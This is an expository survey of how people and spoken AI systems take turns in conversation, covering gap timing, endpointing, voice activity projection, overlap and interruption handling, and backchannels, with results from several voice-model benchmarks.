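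An experiment by Bögels and Torreira shows how listeners decide when to start replying. They cut off questions such as "So you're a student at Radboud University?" after "student" and asked participants to press a button when the turn ended. Participants took about 400 milliseconds, as though they had to notice the silence first. When "student" had the intonation of a finished question, they took about 100 milliseconds. A system that decides from a transcript alone would miss this cue.

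Corps, Knudsen and Meyer (2022), in *Overrated gaps*, argue that gap lengths reveal much less about planning than this account assumes. They allow 300 milliseconds to understand a remark and 600 to plan a reply, so a remark would have to last about 900 milliseconds for the next speaker to start exactly as it ended. They measured stretches of uninterrupted speech in German and Dutch conversations, leaving out backchannels, and found that 48% of the German stretches and 67% of the Dutch were shorter than 900 milliseconds. Yet the next speaker started, on average, 54 milliseconds before the end in German and 66 milliseconds after it in Dutch.

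Their explanation is that many of these stretches were not replies. In one American recording, Phil is inviting Brad to lunch while Brad is still worrying about a third person, and each continues what he was already saying. So the gap between Phil's words and Brad's doesn't indicate how quickly either planned a response.

This is a serious problem for averages over whole conversations, including Heldner and Edlund's. It matters less for the ten-language study, because an answer to a yes/no question responds to the turn just before it, and it doesn't affect the brain recordings. But Corps and colleagues also find a limit to early planning in the quiz results. The early clue came about 1,700 milliseconds sooner than the late one, but people answered only about 300 milliseconds sooner, so prediction helped them answer quickly, but they probably still had planning to finish when the question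 ended.

The argument also applies to training data. A model trained on recorded conversations learns when people start speaking, including when they are continuing their own story.

### Delay as a signal

Levinson and Torreira quote a phone call in which a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, "by any chance". After two seconds without a reply, he answers "Probably not" himself.

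A long gap before an answer can be a sign that the answer will be unwelcome. Levinson and Torreira report that Kendrick and Torreira studied recorded conversations and found that plain acceptances became less likely once the gap passed 300 milliseconds, while acceptances were more likely to be qualified with a "yes, but". Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more were associated with refusals and other unwelcome answers. In experiments, Roberts and colleagues found that listeners draw this conclusion from gaps of 600 milliseconds or longer.

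Voice systems often exceed that. In *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Live took a median of 1.2 seconds to respond. Suppose the rail caller asks, "Can I take a bike on that train?" and hears "yes" after 1.2 seconds. The delay would suggest a problem with taking the bike if a clerk were answering, but with the system it shows only how long the software took. It is a separate question whether callers hear reluctance in a voice they know is artificial, or whether fast replies make them feel more connected to it.

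The length of delay that signals reluctance varies between communities. A wait of 0.75 seconds was ordinary in the Garrwa recordings, so a model that learned its timing from American phone calls might well seem pushy to Garrwa speakers.

### Why a silence timer fails

Endpointing by silence does not work well because people tend to pause longer within their turns than between them. In the TurnBench recordings, the median pause lasted 0.51 seconds and the median gap 0.38 seconds, excluding changes of speaker that began in overlap. The figures for Switchboard, an older collection of American phone calls, were almost identical. This pattern is expected under the 1974 rules, because the current speaker continues only if nobody else starts.

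In an invented example, a caller describing a strange noise to a garage pauses ten times in the middle of turns, for 0.2, 0.25, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45, 0.57, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1 seconds, with a median of 0.51 seconds. The garage's system waits for a fixed length of silence and then takes 0.2 seconds to start talking.

With the timer at 0.3 seconds, the system mistakes eight of the ten pauses for endings. At 0.5 seconds it mistakes five, and it answers every finished turn after 0.7 seconds, as late as a person who is about to refuse. At one second it mistakes two, and the caller waits 1.2 seconds for every reply. Matching the median human gap of 0.38 seconds would require a timer of 0.18 seconds, and the system would then mistake all ten pauses for endings.

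OpenAI's Server VAD (voice activity detection) is an endpointer that relies on silence alone. In TurnBench it caught 95.5% of turn endings, at a median of 0.28 seconds, but it also fired during 52.5% of the pauses. OpenAI's Semantic VAD waits longer when the words suggest that the speaker hasn't finished. It fired during only 1.8% of the pauses, but it caught just 30.3% of the endings within the three seconds allowed. Using the words clearly helps with pauses, but this endpointer misses so many endings that it would often leave the caller in silence.

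### Predicting who will speak next

In 2022, Erik Ekstedt and Gabriel Skantze introduced a different approach, voice activity projection, which estimates who will be talking over the next two seconds. A neural network receives each speaker's audio on a separate channel. The method divides this two-second period into four slots per speaker, with the shorter slots first, and each slot either contains speech or doesn't. The eight slots allow 2⁸, or 256, patterns of speech and silence, and the network assigns a probability to each. Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the rest of each recording shows who spoke.

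After the rail caller's "When's the last train to Leeds on", a good network should give most of the probability to futures in which the caller resumes. After "Sunday?", it should favour futures in which the caller stays quiet and the other side talks. The system adds up the probabilities of the futures in which the caller keeps the turn, and treats the turn as over when the total falls below a threshold. The designer still has to choose the threshold, but it is now a probability instead of a length of silence, and the total can fall below it before the caller stops speaking.

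Jiang and colleagues compared this method with 13 other systems. They used 30 hours of English conversation between 106 voice actors, recorded in pairs, in six styles ranging from casual chat to argument. Three people labelled every stretch of speech. A system got credit for a turn ending if it responded between 0.25 seconds before the ending and three seconds after. For systems that produced probabilities, Jiang and colleagues chose the threshold that caught the most endings on practice data while triggering a response during no more than 10% of pauses. The table shows eight of the systems.

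| System | Turn endings caught | Pauses mistaken for endings | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Server VAD | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| Voice activity projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |
| ESPnet turn-taking predictor | 82.6% | 7.8% | 0.86 s |
| Kyutai's semantic endpointer | 77.3% | 5.9% | 1.01 s |
| SmartTurn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1.02 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| OpenAI Semantic VAD | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
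| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s |

Among the systems that kept false alarms within the limit, voice activity projection detected the most endings, but it still missed about one in six. Its median delay was 368 milliseconds. The people in the recordings were much faster, and in smooth changes of speaker they typically began 151 milliseconds before the other person finished. This is a demanding comparison because the conversations were lively, with 64% of speaker changes beginning in overlap, compared with 43% in Switchboard.

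The delays are not all comparable either. Voice activity projection only determines whether a turn is over, so a product built on it would need additional time to produce an answer. The delays for Gemini and Moshi include that time, and Gemini's also include the network connection. Jiang and colleagues tested both models by playing them one side of each recorded conversation, so the recorded person kept responding to the original partner regardless of what the model said. Moshi gradually fell silent in these long sessions, which explains at least some of its low score.

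### Full-duplex models in short tests

In short clips, Moshi had the opposite problem. Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, created the first version of the benchmark that Kyutai later used to measure its reinforcement learning. Its tests cover the same four behaviours as Kyutai's rewards: pauses, finished turns, backchannels and interruptions. Its main measure is the takeover rate,

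takeover rate = (TO₁ + TO₂ + … + TO_N) / N

where N is the number of test cases. TO is 0 if the model stays silent or gives only a backchannel, which they define as a single word lasting under a second, and 1 if it says anything more.

The test used 216 pauses of 0.4 to 1 second and 119 finished turns from recorded video calls, plus 137 pauses in synthetic speech. A system should take over after finished turns but not during pauses, so the two rates are informative only when compared. Moshi took over in 98% of the real pauses and after 94% of the finished turns, so it hardly distinguished between them. Freeze-Omni, a cascaded system, took over more often in the real pauses (48%) than after the finished turns (34%). Only the early 2025 version of Gemini Live took over clearly more often after the finished turns (66%) than in the real pauses (31%), and it took 1.3 seconds to reply.

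Moshi replied after 0.27 seconds on average, close to human speed. By that measure alone, it would have looked like the best conversationalist of the four.

### What the speaker wants

Someone who asks "Who even designs these things?" while struggling with a ticket machine may not want an answer, even though the question is finished. Full-Duplex-Bench is built on the assumption that every finished turn should get a prompt reply. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) therefore introduces TACT, a benchmark for judging a reply's timing by what the speaker seems to want.

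TACT contains 9,728 episodes totaling 73.2 hours. Most come from five collections of recorded conversation, and the rest are synthetic. Each episode leads up to a moment when the system must speak or wait. The system gets the conversation so far, 3.2 minutes on average, and a profile of the speaker's habits, such as how long that person usually pauses. At least three annotators label the speaker's intent, and a language model's label is combined with theirs at a weight of 30%.

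For each of six intents, Shamsaie and Modarressi fitted a curve to people's reply times in real conversations. The examples below are invented, and times run from the end of the turn.

| Intent | Example | Share of episodes | When people reply | Probability of no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants an answer now | "Which platform?" | 31.6% | 0.4 s on average | 5% |
| Holding the floor | "I need a ticket to, um" | 18.2% | median 3.0 s | 90% |
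| Invites reflection | "Was I wrong to leave?" | 16.1% | median 1.9 s | 40% |
| Invites the listener to come in early | "That café by the, the" | 15.3% | most often 0.19 s before the end | 45% |
| Abandoning the turn | "I could always… oh, I don't know" | 9.6% | about 2.8 s on average | 50% |
| Rhetorical | "Who even designs these things?" | 9.2% | median 2.6 s | 85% |

The last column is less reliable than the others. It shows how acceptable the annotators found silence, which TACT uses as the probability that a person would stay silent. For rhetorical turns that probability is 85%, but people stayed silent after only 74% of them.

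The timing score compares the system's choice with the human curve at every moment from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after it:

penalty = ∫ w(t) · (H(t) − A(t))² dt

score = 1 − penalty / ∫ w(t) dt

H(t) is the proportion of people who would have started speaking by time t. A(t) is 0 until the system starts speaking and 1 from then on. The weight w(t) makes errors count most at the times when people usually reply. When the annotators disagree about the intent, H(t) is a blend of the curves for the intents they chose.

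For example, "Was I wrong to leave?" invites the listener to reflect. To keep the sums short, we give every second equal weight and round the human curve to one value per second. The table shows the penalty for three possible responses. The two seconds before the question ends add nothing to the penalty because no response has started yet.

| Seconds after the question | People who have started | Instant reply | Reply after 2 s | No reply |
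|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1–2 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2–3 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 3–4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4–5 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Total penalty | | 2.31 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The largest possible penalty over seven seconds is 7, so the instant reply scores 1 − 2.31/7 = 0.67 and the other two score 0.88. TACT's actual weights would penalize the instant reply more, because they are concentrated in the seconds when people usually answer. After "Which platform?", the same instant reply would score above 0.9.

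Under the formula, the best moment to start speaking in any one episode is when half of all people would have started. If fewer than half would ever reply, the best choice is to stay silent. A system that found this midpoint every time would score better on timing than real people, whose timing varies, although Shamsaie and Modarressi treat the human score as an estimate of the best possible result.

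No current system is near that point. The overall score in the next table averages results across four kinds of situation, including backchannels and interruptions, and also accounts for reply length and disruptive overlap. The last column gives each system's rank under TACT, followed by its rank under the simpler scoring of Full-Duplex-Bench.

| System | Pauses | Finished turns | Overall | Rank (TACT / simpler) |
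|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 / 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 2 / 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 4 / 4 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 5 / 5 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 6 / 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 7 / 8 |
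| Freeze-Omni | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 8 / 9 |
| SyncLLM | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 9 / 10 |
| Moshi | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 10 / 2 |
| dGSLM | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 11 / 11 |
| Never speaking | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.18 | |
| People | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | |

OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 leads Gemini with high thinking, but the gap is within the margin of error. The order of Gemini's two settings depends on the scoring. Under the simpler rules, Gemini with minimal thinking came first, with a median reply time of 0.31 seconds, and Gemini with high thinking came seventh, at 0.74 seconds. TACT instead ranks high thinking above minimal. Neither TACT nor TurnBench tested GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live, so these scores are for the previous generation of models.

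Seven of the eleven systems did worse on pauses than a program that never speaks. That program scored 0.42, which is surprisingly low for a test in which waiting is usually right, perhaps because the composite score also counts the length of replies.

The models' main fault was replying too soon. People replied within a second 78% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but after only 12% of turns that invited reflection and 7% of rhetorical ones. Moshi replied within a second 95 to 97% of the time regardless of the speaker's intent, and even the more cautious models did so 62 to 76% of the time. After rhetorical turns, the best commercial system held back 24% of the time, compared with 74% for people.

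There is good evidence that TACT measures something listeners care about. Five raters judged 1,280 further episodes, covering 88 combinations of system and condition. Their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.81 with TACT's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.46 for the simpler yes-or-no scoring and 0.39 for speed alone. Adding the speaker's intent to the yes-or-no scoring raised its correlation to 0.62, so the finer measurement of time accounts for a good part of TACT's improvement. However, all the human curves come from English conversations, and the best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans.

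Shamsaie and Modarressi also tested whether the systems adapt to the person they are talking to. They swapped the profiles, so that a system might receive a description of a fast talker while listening to someone who pauses a lot. A system that used the profile should have changed its timing. On a scale from 0 (identical timing) to 1 (no resemblance), no system shifted by more than 0.024, while the corresponding difference in human behaviour was 0.23. Most of the systems received the profile as a written summary, whereas people learn someone's rhythm by listening. A model might do better if its developers trained it to learn it by listening too.

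## Overlap and interruption: who keeps the floor

People would still talk over a system that detected the end of every turn perfectly. They would murmur agreement, supply a missing word, interrupt with a correction or speak to someone else in the room, and the system would have to respond differently to each.

### How people overlap

In Switchboard, 43% of speaker changes begin in overlap. But in the phone calls Kim analysed, both people were talking for less than 5% of the speaking time. If the two collections are at all alike, most overlaps must be very short.

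In papers from the 1970s and 1980s, Gail Jefferson showed that overlaps start in predictable places. Many begin at or just before a transition-relevance place, when the listener has correctly predicted the end of the turn but the speaker adds another word. Others begin a little earlier, once the listener has recognised the speaker's point, or when the speaker stumbles and the listener tries to help. Someone who comes in at these points has usually been listening closely.

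The invented examples below show three kinds of overlap. They use Jefferson's notation, in which brackets mark overlapping words, colons mark stretched sounds, capitals mark loud speech and a hyphen marks a word cut short.

| Kind of overlap | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| At a possible turn end | It goes at ten fifteen [tonight.] | [Is it] direct? |
| Joint completion | If we miss that one, [we're stuck.] | [we're stuck] till morning. |
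| Competitive interruption | You could always go on [Su- on Su::nday and] | [NO I'M I'M WORKING] on Sunday. |

Only the third kind of overlap in the table is a contest for the floor. In *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (2000), Emanuel Schegloff set aside the kinds in which nobody is competing, which include the first two in the table, backchannels, and things people do together, such as laughing or exchanging greetings. When two people compete, they adjust their speech syllable by syllable. They get louder or higher, stretch a sound, or cut a word off and repeat it. When one speaker does this, the other has to match it or drop out, and one of them usually drops out within a few syllables. In the last example, the first speaker restarts and stretches "Sunday", then gives up after "and".

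People also differ in how much overlap they welcome. The linguist Deborah Tannen recorded a Thanksgiving dinner in 1978 at which guests from New York talked over others to show enthusiasm, while guests from California tended to hear this as interruption and stop talking. Status also affects who interrupts, though not always in the expected way. Tonja Jacobi and Dylan Schweers found that senior justices on the US Supreme Court interrupted junior justices more often than the reverse, but findings are mixed on whether doctors or patients interrupt more in medical consultations.

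### Yield, continue or adapt

A full-duplex model that hears speech while it is talking can continue, yield or adapt its sentence. Suppose the rail enquiry system is saying, "The last train on Sunday leaves at ten fifteen from platform four." It should continue if the caller says "mhm" and yield if the caller says "Sorry, Saturday". If the caller asks "Direct?", it could work the answer into its sentence by saying, "leaves at ten fifteen, yes, direct, from platform four".

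Most tests allow a speaker who is overlapped only to yield or continue. In *Continue, Adapt, or Yield*, Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) also considered adapting, and looked at how often people choose each of the three. In 20 hours of unscripted English conversation, they identified 2,591 times when a listener spoke during someone else's turn. About 73% were backchannels, 14% were collaborative (such as supplying a missing word or asking for clarification) and 13% were attempts to take the floor. An AI model assigned these labels, and a human reviewer agreed with 49 of a sample of 60, so the proportions are approximate, but attempts to take the floor were clearly a minority.

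Lu and colleagues then tested PersonaPlex on some of these moments. They gave it up to two minutes of the conversation, with one speaker's words as its own, and had it take over that speaker's part just before the listener came in. The table compares PersonaPlex with the original speakers at the 208 moments when both PersonaPlex and the original speaker were talking and gave a response that could be scored.

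| Listener's contribution | Speaker | Continued | Adapted | Yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backchannel | People | 71.6% | 23.5% | 4.9% |
| Backchannel | PersonaPlex | 70.4% | 21.0% | 8.6% |
| Collaboration | People | 22.7% | 68.2% | 9.1% |
| Collaboration | PersonaPlex | 42.4% | 34.8% | 22.7% |
| Interruption | People | 14.8% | 45.9% | 39.3% |
| Interruption | PersonaPlex | 16.4% | 32.8% | 50.8% |

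Lu and colleagues found that people yielded to only 39.3% of interruptions. More often, people acknowledged or answered the other person and kept talking. A benchmark that accepts only prompt yielding would mark most of these responses wrong. The yield rate is low partly because the study's definition of an interruption includes unsuccessful attempts to take the floor. The researchers also judged only the next ten seconds, so they may have missed people who yielded later.

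PersonaPlex handled backchannels much as people did, but it adapted to collaborative contributions only half as often. In one conversation, the listener supplied a name that the speaker was struggling to remember. The original speaker took up the suggestion, but PersonaPlex carried on with a different name. The true gap may be smaller than the table shows. The labelling model was given the original speaker's reaction, so it may have been more likely to label a contribution collaborative when the speaker took it up. However, the comparison leaves out the moments when PersonaPlex had already gone quiet, which happened in 86 of the 300 trials.

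### Telling an interruption from a noise

A model needs time to recognise what it is hearing before it can choose well between stopping and carrying on. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models by playing them one of four kinds of synthetic speech while they were talking: an interruption, a backchannel, a remark the user made to someone else ("Hey Grandma, I'm fine"), or another person's voice in the background. The last two were quieter and more muffled. A good system should answer the interruption and carry on after the other three.

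| System | Answered the interruption | Time to stop for it | Carried on after a backchannel | Carried on after a remark to someone else | Carried on after background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 0.23 s | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 1.42 s | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Moshi | 50% | 1.16 s | 6% | 19% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 2.20 s | 93% | 99% | 30% |
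| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24% | 2.25 s | 98% | 90% | 98% |

These systems date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show a trade-off that newer systems still face. GPT-4o Realtime stopped about 0.2 seconds after the start of any of the four sounds. That is roughly one syllable, too little to reliably tell "wait" from "mm-hmm". Nova Sonic, at the other extreme, ignored nearly every sound, including most of the real interruptions.

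Lin and colleagues also compared each model's voice before an interruption with its voice when it answered. GPT-4o Realtime sped up by 19 words a minute and raised its pitch slightly, while Moshi sped up by 60 words a minute and lowered its pitch. People adjust their voices during the overlap, while they are still competing for the floor, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether models do the same.

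GPT-Live seems to trade slower stops for fewer false alarms. Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) describes a test of the ChatGPT app on an iPhone the day after launch, in which engineers played recorded speech through an artificial mouth. GPT-Live took about 1.4 seconds to fall silent after a real interruption, half a second longer than Advanced Voice Mode. But it stopped for only one of 60 coughs and snippets of background speech, while Advanced Voice Mode stopped for 22. Both modes eventually stopped for all 30 real interruptions.

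At four or five syllables a second, GPT-Live would say about six syllables before stopping, which is longer than people usually compete for the floor. Many users may prefer that to a voice that stops whenever someone nearby speaks, though Agora didn't survey users. But in a noisy room where nobody was talking to it, GPT-Live answered background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second periods, while the older modes stayed silent. Agora discloses that it sells networking for voice applications. Its stopping times include network and playback delays, and it tested only one phone in one place.

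OpenAI similarly reports that, in its own tests, GPT-Live-1 beat its earlier GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench. The benchmark also covers pauses and ordinary turn-taking, so better handling of overlap may explain only part of that gain.

### The right words at the right time

A system can stop promptly for an interruption and then give a useless answer. In *DuplexAct-Bench*, Xing, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore required a response to fall within time limits and score at least 2.5 out of 5 for content. An AI judge scored most of the content. They tested 12 systems, not including GPT-Live, on 1,290 trials in English and Chinese, though some systems took only the English trials.

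The trials covered six behaviours. In some trials, the system got its instructions from a written profile before the conversation began. In others, the user gave the instruction during the conversation, or the system had to work out the right behaviour for itself. The table shows the best success rate any system achieved in each case.

| Behaviour | Instructed beforehand | Instructed during the conversation | No instruction |
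|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the user | 50.0% | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Stopping for the user's interruption and answering it | not tested | not tested | 47.6% |
| Carrying on while the user speaks | 96.3% | 20.0% (interpreting), 30.0% (singing) | 100% |
| Staying silent | 88.8% | 80.0% | not tested |
| Speaking up without being asked | 35.0% | not tested | 8.8% |
| Backchannelling | 30.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

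Xing and colleagues counted only the trials in which the system was talking when the user interrupted. GPT Realtime 2.1 did best, handling 47.6% of these interruptions successfully, followed by Gemini 2.5 Native Audio with 42.4% and Qwen3.5-Omni with 39.8%. Four of the 12 systems managed less than 10%. Even the best system failed more than half the time, either because it kept talking too long or because it didn't give a timely, relevant answer.

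Without instructions, GPT Realtime 2.1 also scored 100% at continuing to talk through harmless speech. But it scored zero at simultaneous interpreting and at singing along with the user, which both require a model to use what it hears while it is speaking. It may therefore have kept talking partly because it made little use of the user's speech, rather than because it judged well what to ignore.

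When the task was to interrupt the user, GPT Realtime 2.1 scored 4.12 out of 5 for content, the highest of any system. But it succeeded in only 2.5% of trials with instructions beforehand and 1.3% in each of the other two conditions. An interruption counted only if it began before the user finished speaking, so the model's responses were probably appropriate but too late.

Nemotron 3 VoiceChat did much better at interrupting when instructed beforehand, with a 50% success rate. But it failed every trial in which it had to keep talking while the user spoke, and every trial with a profile instruction to stay silent. Its successful interruptions may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to talk.

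### Testing with a simulated caller

Most of these tests play recorded or synthetic speech that doesn't respond to what the model says. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model with a synthetic voice to play a customer. The voice systems had to complete 278 tasks for a shop, an airline or a phone company, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight. A call succeeded only if the company's database ended up in the correct state.

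GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31 to 51% with clean audio and a caller who never interrupted. Under realistic conditions, with noise, varied accents, interruptions and backchannels, they completed 26 to 38%. Most of the gap between text and voice was therefore present even when the caller never interrupted. Systems often failed because they misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out.

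Turn-taking did matter, though. On the shop tasks, Ray and colleagues added only interruptions, backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people. OpenAI's success rate fell from 71% to 57% and Google's from 45% to 33%, while xAI's rose slightly, from 48% to 52%. In the full realistic test, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 almost always responded or gave way when it should have, but it correctly ignored only 6% of the sounds that needed no response. Google's and xAI's systems ignored just over half of these sounds but responded less reliably. In one call, Google's system broke off to reply "Sure, take your time" when the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else.

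These results depend on how the simulated customer behaves. *Prompts versus Rules* (Wang, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) audited 20 of the benchmark's shop conversations and found that the customer interrupted 219 times in 346 agent turns, or 0.63 times per turn, but produced only 13 backchannels. That is about 17 interruptions for every backchannel. In the human conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, backchannels outnumbered interruptions by almost 6 to 1. People may well interrupt a customer-service machine more than they interrupt each other when chatting, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

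The benchmark's instructions are a more likely explanation. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, the software prompts a language model to judge whether the customer has heard enough to respond. It separately prompts the model to judge whether the customer should backchannel, with the advice "When in doubt, say NO". If both answers are yes, the customer interrupts.

A high score on τ-Voice therefore shows that a system can cope with an impatient customer who hardly ever says "mhm", but it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a patient one. A system that stops whenever it hears a backchannel loses little on this benchmark because it hears so few. A system that waits to work out what it is hearing, as GPT-Live seems to, gains little from ignoring backchannels but still scores lower for being slow to stop. Comparing systems on τ-Voice has some value because they all face the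 same caller, but a more typical caller might change the ranking.

Benchmark designers could deal with this by reporting what their simulated users did and by testing each system with several kinds of caller. Wang and colleagues built a caller that follows fixed rules, and changing one setting raised its interruptions from 0.24 to 0.54 per agent turn. They work for Dialpad, which builds voice agents, and the audit favours their approach. They didn't compare either caller with real customers or measure how a different caller would change the agents' scores.

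The audit's counts may not apply to version 2.0 of τ-Voice. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, says in its methods guide, *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, that the new version uses GPT-5.5 as the caller and that its scores aren't comparable with those from version 1.0. GPT-Live-1 also runs under special settings, with a caller that generates speech in real time and extra instructions to pass reasoning and software tasks to a background model. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra in the background, ranks first on Tau3, a set of spoken tasks that covers the same three industries. If that test used similar settings, the ranking doesn't compare the voice models alone.

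### When a voice should give way, and when it should cut in

Most commercial systems stop as soon as the user speaks, a default that Jeon and Choi (2026), in *PersonaKit (PK)*, call "always-yield". This default suits an assistant well. People sometimes keep talking when interrupted because they want to be heard, but a booking system has no such interest, and a user who interrupts it by mistake can ask it to go on. The human yield rate of 39.3% is therefore a poor target for a booking system, even if it might sound natural.

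The default of stopping immediately works badly when the sound wasn't an interruption, or when the user hasn't yet heard something important. Suppose a voice is saying, "Take two tablets, but not if you've had a drink," and the user says "okay, thanks" after "tablets." If the voice stopped there, the user would miss the warning. Finishing the sentence would take about a second.

Whether users want a voice to yield when they interrupt also seems to depend on the role it is playing. Jeon and Choi's software lets researchers set how often a character yields, finishes its sentence or overrides the user. In a pilot study, five people talked to eight characters, each in three versions. For the AI assistant and the librarian, participants chose the always-yield version 70% of the time. For the drill sergeant and the tavern keeper, they chose it only 20% of the time, and 60% of the time they chose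 a version that left the decision to the language model. One participant enjoyed being ignored by the drill sergeant: "Just like a real boot camp sometimes." These results are only tentative because each pair of characters received ten votes, all from the same five people.

Deciding when a spoken AI should interrupt a person is harder. The trials in Xing and colleagues' benchmark include an alarm going off while the user is talking, and a discussion of job candidates in which the user wants to consider marriage and pregnancy plans. In the second, the model MiniCPM-o 4.5 interrupted and explained why these were inappropriate grounds for a hiring decision.

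The alarm is the easier case because waiting could put the user in danger. The objection about hiring could have waited a few seconds until the end of the turn, when the model would have known whether the user was going to reject the idea anyway. An interruption seems easiest to justify when waiting would leave the user worse off, or when the user has asked for it, as a language learner might ask a tutor to point out mistakes immediately. Such a request may also make the interruption more likely to succeed. The best system in the benchmark interrupted successfully in 50% of trials when a profile told it to, but no system exceeded 15% when it had to decide for itself.

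## Backchannels: showing that one is listening

In the conversations that Lu and colleagues analysed, most of what listeners said during someone else's turn was "mhm", "yeah" and the like. These responses are called backchannels. The name comes from the linguist Victor Yngve, who wrote in 1970 that the person who has the turn also receives short messages such as "yes" and "uh-huh" through a "back channel".

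Suppose a friend says, "I put my bag on the train, went back for a coffee, and the doors closed." An "mhm" after "coffee" invites the friend to go on, and conversation analysts call it a continuer. An "oh no" after "closed" is an assessment, which shows that the listener understands what happened and why it matters. If the listener swapped the two, "oh no" would make no sense and "mhm" would sound cold.

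Emanuel Schegloff argued in 1982 that a listener who says "uh huh" is passing up a chance to speak, including the chance to ask what the speaker meant. The speaker can therefore assume that nothing has gone wrong so far, although the listener hasn't demonstrated any understanding. Charles Goodwin found in 1986 that speakers tend to keep talking through a continuer, such as "uh huh", but wait for an assessment, such as "wow", to end before starting the next part of the story.

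### What a distracted listener does to a story

In 2000, Janet Bavelas, Linda Coates and Trudy Johnson tested what happens to speakers when these responses are missing. In two experiments with 63 pairs of strangers, one person in each pair told the other a true story about a close call, such as a near-accident. The researchers divided the listeners' responses into generic ones, such as nods and "mhm", which would suit almost any story, and specific ones, such as a wince or a gasp, which suited only what the narrator was saying at that moment.

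Some listeners also had a task that distracted them from the story. In one version, they had to press a button whenever the narrator used a word beginning with "t", which required them to hear every word but gave them no reason to follow the events. These listeners responded less often, and their specific responses fell the most. Their narrators told the stories less well, particularly at what should have been the dramatic ending. Some finished abruptly, while others went over the ending again or explained why it had been a close call when that should have been obvious.

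So a listener's behaviour affects how well the other person talks. The experiments don't show how much of the effect came from the missing gasps, because distraction also changes a listener's face and gaze, which a voice model doesn't have. Still, the listeners who pressed buttons are a good human comparison for a system that detects speech without following what is said.

Specific responses also influence what the speaker says next. Jackson Tolins and Jean Fox Tree found in 2014 that narrators usually moved on to new events after a generic response, but elaborated on what they had just said after a specific one. A machine that said "oh no" at the wrong moment could lead the speaker away from what they were going to say, while a misplaced "mhm" would probably do little harm.

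### Cues that invite a backchannel

Speakers signal when a backchannel would be welcome, partly through pitch. In 2000, Nigel Ward and Wataru Tsukahara published a rule for English that uses no words at all:

1. Find a stretch where the speaker's pitch is in the lowest 26% of that person's usual values.
2. Check that the stretch has lasted at least 110 milliseconds.
3. Check that it follows at least 700 milliseconds of speech.
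4. Check that there has been no backchannel in the past 800 milliseconds.
5. If all this holds, wait 700 milliseconds and say "mhm".

If the friend's pitch drops two seconds into the story, on "coffee", the low stretch has lasted long enough by 2.11 seconds, and the "mhm" comes at 2.81 seconds. The rule does not depend on what the friend is saying.

Most of the rule's predictions fell at moments when the real listener stayed silent. This overstates the rule's errors, because people let many invitations to respond pass, and another listener might have taken them. Ward had earlier tried a similar rule in live Japanese conversations. A person started each conversation, then a program took over the listening noises, and the speakers didn't notice.

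Pitch is one of several cues that invite backchannels. Agustín Gravano and Julia Hirschberg reported in 2011 that American listeners were more likely to backchannel after phrases that ended with rising pitch and were slightly louder, and that the likelihood grew with the number of cues present. Words such as "you know?" can also invite a response.

Backchannel habits differ between languages. Japanese listeners often come in partway through a clause, while English speakers mostly wait for the end of one, and Mandarin speakers backchannel far less than either. In Egyptian Arabic, a steep fall in pitch is a cue for a backchannel, but Ward and Yaffa Al Bayyari found that Americans tend to hear the same fall as a sign of displeasure. A model that learned backchanneling from American phone calls could therefore do it too often in Mandarin and miss the cues for it in Egyptian Arabic.

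### How a model produces "mhm"

Moshi has no separate component for backchannels. To backchannel, it produces the end-of-padding token, then a word such as "yeah" in its text stream with a few frames of sound, and goes back to padding. GPT-Live can backchannel each time it selects its next action, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

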